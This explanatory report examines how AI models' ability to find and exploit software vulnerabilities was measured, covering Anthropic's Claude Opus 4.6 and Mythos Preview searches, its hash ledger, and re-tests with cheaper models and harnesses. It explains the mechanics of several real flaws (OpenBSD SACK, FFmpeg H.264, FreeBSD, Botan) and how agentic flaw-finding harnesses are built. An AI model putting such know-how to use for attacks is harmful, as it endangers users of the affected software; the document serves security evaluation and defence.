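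Testers can instead have the new model search for other flaws in the same program. This task is harder than the earlier model's, because developers have fixed the flaws that model found, which were probably among the easier ones. If the new model finds fewer flaws, it may be weaker, or there may be fewer left to find. Using a different program avoids this problem, but its flaws may be easier or harder to find than those in the first program.

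A fairer comparison is to run the old and new models on the same copy of the code before anyone reports the results. Anthropic does something close to this when it runs several Claude models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause. The older model has to be available, and the tester has to pay for both searches. If an AI company then trains a later model on records of these searches, the answers could end up in its training data even though nobody outside the company has seen them.

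A fixed flaw can still be useful for testing exploitation. Anthropic took Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had since fixed, and used them to compare how often different Claude models could write a working exploit. Because the models were given the flaws, publishing the flaws' locations does little harm to this test, but publishing a working exploit would do much more harm.

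Keeping newly found flaws secret for longer would preserve the test but leave users exposed. Anthropic's policy allows at most 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. In the meantime, the company can prove that it has a report by publishing a hash, a short string calculated from the report file. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but once the file is published, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of these hashes. It published the one for the FreeBSD report on 20 March, five days before the patch came out.

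The hash shows that Anthropic had the report before the fix was public, but not how the model found the flaw, how many searches failed or whether a near copy was in the training data. An outside evaluator could use the same method for a private test by publishing the hash of the answer key before running any model and releasing the key afterwards. Releasing the key would let outsiders check that the evaluator hadn't changed the answers to suit the results, but the test would no longer be private.

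## Anthropic's zero-day tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was close to the top score on most of Anthropic's benchmarks, and it might have been recalling known flaws rather than finding them. Carlini and colleagues therefore spent several weeks using it to search current software and to write exploits for some of the flaws it found. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software, and that it did not plan a general release.

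Anthropic had already run such searches with its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 the company told Axios that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers ran the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and gave it tools such as debuggers. A month later, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high in severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

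The April article added direct comparisons between the two models, along with the cost of some searches.

### How the search works

The researchers used the same simple harness as in their earlier searches. They start a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, that holds the program and its source code. Inside it they run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a one-paragraph prompt that is essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It can use a debugger or add code that prints what the program is doing. It then either reports that it found no bug or writes a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

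The researchers ask each agent to focus on a different file so that many agents don't find the same flaw. Large projects have thousands of files, so the model first rates each one from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or checks users' logins might get a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files and work down the list.

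When an agent reports a flaw, a second Mythos Preview agent receives the report and a request to confirm that it is "real and interesting". This step mainly removes real bugs that would affect almost nobody. Both agents use the same model, so the second may make the same mistakes as the first. For memory errors, a crash that a sanitizer can confirm is a better check. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher also generally reviews a finding before the company reports it.

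Rating the files replaces work that people did in earlier tests, where Heelan chose the code he showed to o3 and Google's team sorted the commits for Big Sleep. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found almost all of the flaws without human help after the first prompt. People still chose the projects and got them running. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile blog post, objects that the model was autonomous only within harnesses people had built and on code they had selected. The objection is true, but it applies to nearly every system in this field, and a request to find a flaw somewhere in an operating system is far more open than the prompts Heelan used.

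Because of the ranking, an agent may never examine a low-rated file that contains a flaw. Carlini and colleagues do not report how often the model rated a vulnerable file too low.

### Why the researchers chose memory errors

Most of the flaws described in the April article are memory errors, such as writes past the end of a buffer. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for focusing on these errors. Operating systems, browsers and other critical programs are largely written in C and C++, where such errors occur. Experts have examined this code so often that the easy bugs are mostly gone, so finding the remaining ones is a good test. The errors are easy to confirm. The team also had long experience with them and could check the results efficiently.

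The third reason matters most for judging the results because a sanitizer can confirm a memory error automatically. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real, whereas most of o3's reports in Heelan's experiment were false.

Perfect precision on "real bugs" is a lower standard than perfect precision on vulnerabilities. The 112 reports probably came from the same two weeks as the 22 vulnerabilities, in which case only about one in five confirmed bugs was a vulnerability. The others were presumably faults that an attacker could not use.

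Logic flaws have no such automatic check. Every operation is valid, but the program does something its rules forbid, such as letting a user in without a password. Fuzzers rarely find these flaws because nothing crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many of them, including ways to become an administrator without logging in, but acknowledge that they could no longer confirm reports with near-perfect accuracy.

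One example is a flaw in Botan, an encryption library. Websites and other services prove their identity with certificates, and Botan keeps a store of the ones it trusts. A function called `certificate_known` was supposed to check whether a certificate was in the store. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026), the function looked for a trusted certificate with the same name and key identifier but never checked that the two certificates were the same. Whoever makes a certificate chooses both fields, so an impostor's certificate could pass. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, explains that the function's name was misleading and that Botan 3.11.0 had begun to rely on the function in a new way. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

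As with the flaws in Soft Serve, a sanitizer would not detect the Botan flaw. A tester can still confirm it by writing a small program that presents a false certificate and checks whether Botan accepts it. But each kind of logic flaw needs its own check, and whoever writes the check has to know what the program was supposed to do. This may be one reason memory errors still make up most of the published results. By early November 2026, Anthropic had listed 95 public CVE records for flaws found with Claude, and about 70% were memory errors.

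### Crashes and exploits compared

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input that a tester can control. Each model gets one run per entry point, and the researchers grade the worst crash it causes on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is full control over which instructions the program carries out next, which is usually enough for an attacker to take over the program.

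| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Crashes at tier 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits in the Firefox 147 test | 2 | 181 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on the crash scale. Mythos Preview caused a crash at tier 1 or 2 on about 8.5% of the entry points, a little over twice the rate of the older models. It also produced all ten tier 5 results, each on a separate, fully patched program. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally likely to reach tier 5, the chance that Mythos Preview would produce all ten is about one in a thousand.

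This test avoids several weaknesses of the earlier cases. Each model had the same targets and number of runs, and Anthropic published the number of targets, so readers can see how often the search failed. The sanitizer and the scale grade whatever the model finds, so the test needs no answer key. But the article does not define tiers 2 to 4 or give the budget for each run. It also does not state how many separate flaws caused the 595 crashes, or how many of those flaws were previously unknown. When Wang and colleagues searched OSS-Fuzz projects with GPT-5, the search produced 56 crashes but only 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws.

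The Firefox test measures only exploitation. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. The researchers then had Opus 4.6 try to exploit the flaws, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview later produced 181 working exploits in the same test. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, where a program keeps the values it is working on, but did not complete the exploit.

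The 181 are Mythos Preview's successful attempts to exploit Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and many may have used the same few flaws. Schneier on Security overstates this result by describing it as 181 usable attacks built from flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The target was a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages. It lacked the browser's sandbox, which an attacker would normally need another flaw to escape, and the browser's other extra defences. Both models faced the same simplified target, so the test still shows a large gain, but it does not measure how often Mythos Preview could break into a user's computer through Firefox.

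Anthropic also reports exploits against fully defended systems. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited flaws in every major browser, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four Linux flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. For some of the browser attacks, the model found the flaws and built the first stage by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. Engineers without security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning, but Carlini and colleagues do not report how many such requests failed.

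Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack because Linux's layers of defence stopped it. It did succeed remotely against FreeBSD, where the usual defences happened not to apply to the vulnerable code. Flyingpenguin reports that the researcher who ran the FreeBSD search considers exploiting the flaw the main achievement, rather than finding it, which smaller models managed in a test by the security company AISLE.

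### The OpenBSD flaw

The oldest flaw the article describes was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The bug was in OpenBSD's handling of TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses to make sure data arrives complete.

TCP numbers every byte, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that have arrived so that the sender can resend any that were lost. Originally the receiver could only acknowledge an unbroken run. If bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20 had arrived, it could acknowledge only the first ten. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension from 1996, lets it acknowledge the later bytes too. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998.

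OpenBSD's kernel (its core) stores a list of holes, the ranges of bytes that the other computer has not acknowledged. In the example, the list has one hole, bytes 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement covers part or all of a hole, the kernel shrinks or deletes that hole. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap further on, the kernel adds a hole to the end of the list.

The code had three weaknesses that caused no trouble separately:

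- It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This seemed harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.
- It could not cope with an acknowledgement that deleted the only hole and also added a new one. The kernel would try to attach the new hole to the one it had just deleted, and would write to an address that no longer pointed anywhere. This should never have happened, because the range would have to start at or before the hole and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far.
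- It compared byte numbers in a way that fails when they are very far apart. The numbers have 32 bits and go back to zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. The kernel subtracted one number from the other and looked at whether the result was negative. This gives the right order only if the two numbers are less than half the circle, or 2³¹, apart.

Genuine byte numbers are always close enough for the comparison to work. But the code didn't check the start of the range, so another computer could send a false value about half the circle away. Both contradictory conditions then came out as true, and the machine crashed. An attacker could use this to crash a machine remotely and repeatedly, but not to take control of it or read its data. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

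A fuzzer that sends random data would be unlikely to find this flaw, because the false number has to arrive when the list is in exactly the right state. An agent that reads the code can notice that a condition is supposed to be impossible and look for a way to make it occur. The flaw was 27 years old, but nobody knows how many experts read those lines in that time.

The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It produced several dozen findings besides the SACK flaw, which Carlini and colleagues consider the most serious. The run that found the SACK flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. Anyone repeating the search should therefore budget the full $20,000, and will also need people to prepare the program and check the reports.

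The article does not report how many agents worked on the file containing the SACK code. If there was only one, it found the flaw on its first try, whereas a count of 50 would mean the flaw was much harder for the model to find. This number would measure skill better than the total cost does, and would help others estimate the chance that a second search would miss the flaw.

### An old flaw that was not severe

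FFmpeg is a library that many programs and websites use to read and write video. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, one of the most common video formats. Each frame of an H.264 video consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The decoder uses this table to check whether neighbouring blocks are in the same slice.

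Each entry in the table can hold a number up to 65,535, but the slice counter can go much higher. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number, but if a frame is deliberately built with 65,536 slices, one of them will. The decoder then treats an empty entry as part of the current slice, assumes that a nonexistent neighbouring block is real, and writes outside its memory.

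The mistake dates from 2003, when a developer added H.264 to FFmpeg, and a 2010 reorganisation of the code turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the mistake. A fuzzer that records which lines it has reached would count this one as covered, but the line fails only for one unusual slice number.

The flaw is not very dangerous. It lets an attacker write a few bytes outside a block of memory, and Carlini and colleagues think turning this into a working exploit would be hard. The find is therefore better evidence that the model reads code carefully than that people who watch videos are at risk. In several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000, the model also found other flaws that the researchers call important. Version 8.1 fixed three of these flaws. The researchers had not yet seen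 a false report that passed the sanitizer.

The article describes two Linux exploits in full, both of which used flaws that were already public. Mythos Preview wrote one of them in less than a day for less than $2,000. Anthropic reported these figures, which exclude failed attempts on other flaws.

### What the hashes prove

When Anthropic published these results, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. The company kept the rest secret to protect users, so outsiders could examine only a few of its claims. Those few were detailed enough to check, and the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD flaws are real. But Anthropic chose these examples, so they cannot confirm its claim that the model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. Tom's Hardware criticised the company for basing that claim on 198 manually checked reports.

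Reactions on the day were not all sceptical. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was probably justified. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model did better than earlier ones at capture-the-flag puzzles and much better at simulated attacks with many steps. These results are independent evidence that the model was stronger, but they do not concern the discovery of unknown flaws.

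Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes for about a dozen flaws and exploits so that some of the secret claims could be checked later. These flaws and exploits include attacks on browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in encryption libraries. The hashes are 224 bits long, so finding two different files with the same hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer could make. When Anthropic publishes a file, a matching hash will therefore show that the company already had it on 7 April 2026.

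A hash does not prove what is in a file, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty. Until Anthropic releases them, the hashes only make it harder for the company to change its claims later. Even if all 15 files match their descriptions, they will support only a dozen claims, not thousands.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the file within 135 days of reporting the flaw, which meant by 20 August at the latest for flaws reported by 7 April. On 17 July the article still had all 15 hashes and none of the files, which did not yet break the promise. It is not clear whether Anthropic released the files in time.

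The company has published details of some flaws that appear to match the hashes. The April article mentions a way to bypass certificate checks that had become public that morning, and the record of the Botan flaw has the same date. The article also describes an unnamed virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps customers apart on shared cloud computers, for which Mythos Preview had failed to produce a working exploit. This was probably Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud company AWS develops. AWS (2026) thanks Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker and says it affects only users who have switched on an optional feature. These matches are inferred, because a reader needs the exact original file to check a hash, and changing even one character of the file gives a different result.

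### The public ledger

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic opened a public dashboard with a much larger ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by early November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a structured record of one finding, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the proof of concept. The public sees only the hash until the private disclosure period ends, when the project's name and the other details appear. Anthropic promises never to delete a hash, and marks a finding as withdrawn if it turns out to be wrong or a duplicate of a known one.

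The ledger is stronger than the April scheme because it covers far more findings and makes it harder to reveal only the successes. But its dates are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated or published the hash. For example, the ledger opened two months after the date on the FreeBSD report, so that entry alone does not prove that Anthropic had the report before the patch came out. Confirming when each hash first appeared would require independent copies of the ledger.

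In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the ledger with Anthropic's promises. As of June, he found that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without any details being published, and that another 168 would reach it within a month. These delays don't necessarily breach the policy, which allows extensions and usually adds 45 days after a patch. Garrity points out that so many exceptions make it hard to tell when a deadline has really passed.

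A large update followed around the end of August. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 202 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, whereas the dashboard showed a total of 421. He also counted 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, which he took as a reason to doubt the accuracy of its reports. Some of those withdrawals may be harmless, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the record produces a new hash. Anthropic has partly kept the promises it made about the ledger. Many details are now public, but there were long gaps between updates and the totals did not agree.

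Garrity also found 18 cases in which developers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Some of these flaws may have been unknown when Claude found them and become known while the reports waited for review. Others may have been already public when Claude found them. Telling the two groups apart would require a trustworthy date for each discovery, and the ledger's dates depend on Anthropic's records.

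The number of findings is also uncertain. On 2 November, Anthropic lowered several of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another. Giving each agent a different file evidently did not prevent this, perhaps because the same flaw can be found from several parts of a program. The April figure of "thousands" may also have included duplicates. The corrected total of findings reported to maintainers was 5,087. Developers had patched 629 of these, so most of the details are still secret.

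### Results since Mythos Preview

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, returned to exploit development, the skill that had worried Anthropic most in its internal tests. They were more concerned that Mythos Preview could turn complex flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks than that it could find the flaws. Their concern fits the April figures, in which Mythos Preview roughly doubled the number of ordinary crashes but raised working Firefox exploits from 2 to 181.

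Anthropic has released several newer models since then. In October it began offering approved security professionals versions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on cyber work. The dashboard combines the findings of all Claude models, so it doesn't show how the newer ones compare with the older ones. Its total of candidates (every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models have produced) rose from about 23,000 in May to about 38,000 by early November, but the company may have run more searches. Running the newer models on the same 7,000 entry points, using the same copies of the code that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview searched, would give a better comparison.

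## Repeating the finds with smaller models

Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview on the same targets, and Mythos Preview did much better. That comparison does not show how much the harness contributed, or whether a weaker model in a better harness could have found the same flaws. Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept the ability to find them from most attackers for a time if the finds depended mainly on the model. But if the harness mattered more, anyone with a good harness and a cheap model already had that ability.

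Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, argued that the software harness around a model matters more than the model itself. Later tests suggest that both matter. Cheap models have found real vulnerabilities when run in good harnesses, but weaker models still miss the subtler flaws, and their false reports take more work to filter out.

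### AISLE's re-test

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, tested other models on two of the flaws that Anthropic had described in detail. For the FreeBSD flaw, he extracted the faulty function and asked eight models, most of them small or open-weight (free for anyone to download and run), to assess it for vulnerabilities. He told them that the function handles login data from the network and that the sender controls the data's length. Each model received a single prompt and had no tools.

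All eight models found the overflow. Most calculated that the fixed part of the message header takes up 32 of the buffer's 128 bytes, leaving 96 for a credential of up to 400 bytes, so up to 304 bytes can spill over. DeepSeek R1 counted two more fields and found that only 88 bytes were left, which matches the published exploit. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder because the models had to work out how several weaknesses combined. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, points out that Fort gave the models a strong hint by prompting them to consider how the code compares byte numbers when they wrap around to zero, which is one of those weaknesses. Even with the hint, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw.

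After publication, a reader reported that when he gave GPT-OSS-20b the corrected FreeBSD function, it still flagged the code as vulnerable. Fort then ran several models three times on each version. The table shows the six models with complete results, along with the grades he gave them on the OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the corrected code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
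|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Three of the six models called the function vulnerable every time, whether or not it contained the flaw, so their verdicts alone didn't show whether the flaw was present. Their explanations were more useful, since on the faulty version they identified the missing length check. On the corrected version, the most common argument was that a negative length could get past the new check, but the program stores the length as a number that cannot be negative. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which explanation was correct.

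Fort acknowledges that his prompt probably encouraged the models to report something. He sees the false reports as further support for his view, because they show why a harness must check what the model reports.

Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave plausible plans, but he did not have them build or run anything. Mythos Preview's attack needed over 1,000 bytes, far more than the overflow could hold, so the model split it across 15 network requests. None of the other models proposed this. DeepSeek R1 suggested a different attack that would need only about 160 bytes, which might have worked. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on having a frontier model than finding flaws does.

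AISLE benefits if customers believe that the harness matters more than the model. Fort claims in a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, that the company's system matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells the model. Fort did publish his prompts and the models' full answers, so others could find the hint and check his grades.

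### Judging a passage and searching a project

A model given one faulty function only has to explain what is wrong with it. A model searching a whole project must also judge thousands of sound functions without raising too many false alarms. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 source files. A model that wrongly flagged one file in ten would produce about 3,500 false reports, and few people would read through that many to find the real flaws.

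Fort calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full search. He argues that a good harness narrows the search anyway and gives the model only a short, relevant passage. His argument is reasonable for the FreeBSD function, since a harness can pick out code that handles network data. It is less convincing for the OpenBSD flaw, because a harness would have to suggest looking for wraparound errors without knowing that this code contained one.

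Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to a real search. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the company gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files containing the two flaws, a set of tools and a general instruction to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test by Vidoc Security, run with the open-source coding agent OpenCode, in which Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Opus 4.6 had failed in Semgrep's test, probably because the harness and prompts were different. But Vidoc's two models got different results in the same harness, which suggests that the model matters too. With only three runs each, equally good models would split this completely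 by luck about one time in ten.

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog I've done some things, describes a broader test on nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The programmer who runs the blog gave each model the project's old source code and told it which file to examine, but not what to look for. All the flaws were believed to have become public after the models' training data ended. The best models that attempted all nine, including GPT-5.5, found four. Gemma 4 later matched them with some extra attempts. Full-featured coding agents did no better than a simple harness and cost more. Apart from Gemma 4's extra attempts, the programmer ran each model only once per flaw, and warns that the results prove nothing. Still, they suggest that a typical Mythos Preview find is harder to repeat than the FreeBSD one.

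Fort responded to the criticism of his first test by building nano-analyzer, a short program that scans whole projects. As he describes in *System Over Model*, the program has a cheap model read every source file separately. The model first writes notes on where the file receives outside data and which buffers have a fixed size, then uses those notes and examples of common mistakes to look for flaws. Finally, the model reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the project for evidence against it.

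Fort ran this scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and did not report it in any of three runs on the corrected file. In the first test, the same model had wrongly flagged the corrected function every time, so the new harness apparently made a large difference, but the scoring was also more lenient. A run on the corrected file passed if it reported nothing related to the old flaw, even if it reported other flaws that did not exist.

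He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review. AISLE's researchers sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 or 40 with coding assistants. Several were real, including a bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a memory error about 26 years old. FreeBSD's security team was still assessing the severity of the memory error. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the related tests cost less than $100 in fees, not counting the researchers' time.

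This is good evidence that a cheap model can find unknown flaws in a whole project, but weaker evidence that the model could have replaced Mythos Preview. Fort does not report whether the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found would have ranked high enough for anyone to examine it, and he does not claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. He also expects the scanner to miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's commercial system had found in OpenSSL. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the known flaw.

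### New finds with other models

Niels Provos added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw in 1998. In August 2026, APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published his account of finding the flaw again with models that anyone could pay to use. In his open-source harness, IronCurtain, one agent coordinates the search without reading the code. It uses a shared journal of what the other agents have tried to decide which specialist agent should work next.

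Provos first ran an early version of the harness on the old code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It identified the flaw but could not run OpenBSD, so it produced no proof of concept. He then worked directly with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, guiding it by hand. The model wrote a fuzzer for that one function and found that only two of the 4.3 billion possible differences between byte numbers triggered the flaw. It then built a test that crashed a real copy of OpenBSD. Provos knew what the flaw was throughout, so this repeat is weak evidence on whether the model could have found it unaided.

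Provos's new finds are more informative. After he improved the harness, it found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs across four widely used open-source projects. With Opus 4.6, it found a flaw in a media framework, although Provos had to help with the final proof of concept. He then switched to GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and searched a different library. The harness found an 18-year-old flaw there without his help, and a sanitizer confirmed it. Provos used a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to work out how serious the flaw was.

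A search cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. GLM 5.1 used far more tokens, but its lower prices kept the cost close to Sonnet's. A smaller version of the Qwen model could not run the workflow, and Provos concludes that model quality still "sets the floor" for what a harness can achieve. His results don't show how GLM 5.1 compares with Opus, because the two searched different software. Outsiders could not check the new finds when he published his account, because he withheld the projects' names while their developers worked on fixes.

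Forescout, a security company, tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models on vulnerability research and exploit development, according to Infosecurity Magazine. All of them completed the basic research tasks, so those tasks can no longer separate strong models from weak ones. Half produced working exploits. A year earlier, 55% had failed the research tasks and 93% had failed to develop exploits. DeepSeek 3.2 could handle the basic tasks, and running the whole set with it cost less than $0.70.

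Forescout also found four unknown flaws in OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi networks. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already checked by hand. The company used single prompts, an open-source harness called RAPTOR and its own additions to it, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Forescout's Rik Ferguson said that widely available models now exceed human capability but may not match Mythos Preview in scale, speed and quality.

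### Whether the gap is larger for exploits

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

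Epoch AI is less sure how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for searches with its model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are fewer false reports and better judgement about which flaws are serious.

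*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* gives Mythos Preview more credit, citing a test by XBOW in which the model did substantially better than GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites when both had only the source code. It also quotes XBOW's view that the model is a major advance at finding possible vulnerabilities. A stronger model may also need less help from its harness. An unnamed person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that Mythos Preview finds more with a weaker prompt than earlier models did.

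Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, saw a similar divide between discovery and exploitation. Semgrep tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on finding places where a web application fails to check whether a user may see a requested record. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 39% with a bare prompt, compared with 37% for the best Claude model running in Claude Code. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Dennison said that changing the harness made more difference in Semgrep's tests than changing the model. But he said no open-weight model was close to Mythos Preview at producing working exploits.

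That was soon out of date, at least for browser-engine flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, released in August 2026, built working exploits for such flaws at a rate close to Mythos Preview's. But the models exploited flaws chosen for a benchmark, so the result does not show that GLM 5.3 could have found those flaws or broken into a browser with all its defences in place.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found that open-weight models were catching up with the best closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute put them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models have also found flaws in well-tested software. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent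 running on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to Lbath and colleagues.

### A beginner's find

Greg Otto's *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026) shows how much the choice of target matters. Otto, a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, found a flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on with more than 40,000 installations that is used to manage files and edit code on WordPress websites. An attacker could use the flaw to trick a logged-in administrator's browser into changing the site. An outside organisation validated Otto's report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE record.

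Otto had asked one of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, what kind of software to examine. He ruled out Linux because thousands of researchers already study it, and abandoned software because a flaw there would matter to nobody. Gemini's answer was WordPress add-ons, particularly those that manage files. Researchers find over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities in add-ons. Otto was looking for add-ons that lacked a familiar protection. WordPress provides a token, called a nonce, that helps a site check whether a request came from the intended page.

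By contrast, curl's developers had already used several AI tools on their code before Mythos Preview searched it. Epoch AI reports that the model found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Otto also found one vulnerability, so a count of confirmed flaws would rate the two results equally, even though the flaw in curl had survived far more scrutiny. Otto's find shows that a beginner can now find a real flaw in software that few experts have examined. It is almost no evidence of what a beginner could find in curl or the Linux kernel, and it doesn't show how many other beginners tried and found nothing.

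### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure the effect of the model alone, a tester would run every model in the same harness, on the same copies of the programs, with the same starting hints and budget. The programs should include copies with the vulnerabilities fixed, since the results of Fort's first test looked much stronger before anyone tried a fixed copy. Each model should also have enough runs to distinguish skill from luck.

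Even a shared harness can favour one model. Fort had to write a lot of extra code because GPT-5.4-nano could not reliably put its answers in the requested format, and a harness without that code would have made the model look worse at finding flaws. Running every model in several harnesses would be a better test. If one model does best in all of them, the advantage probably comes from the model. Lbath and colleagues avoid the problem by rating each model and harness together. This is useful for judging what attackers or defenders can do now, but it does not show what a new model would add.

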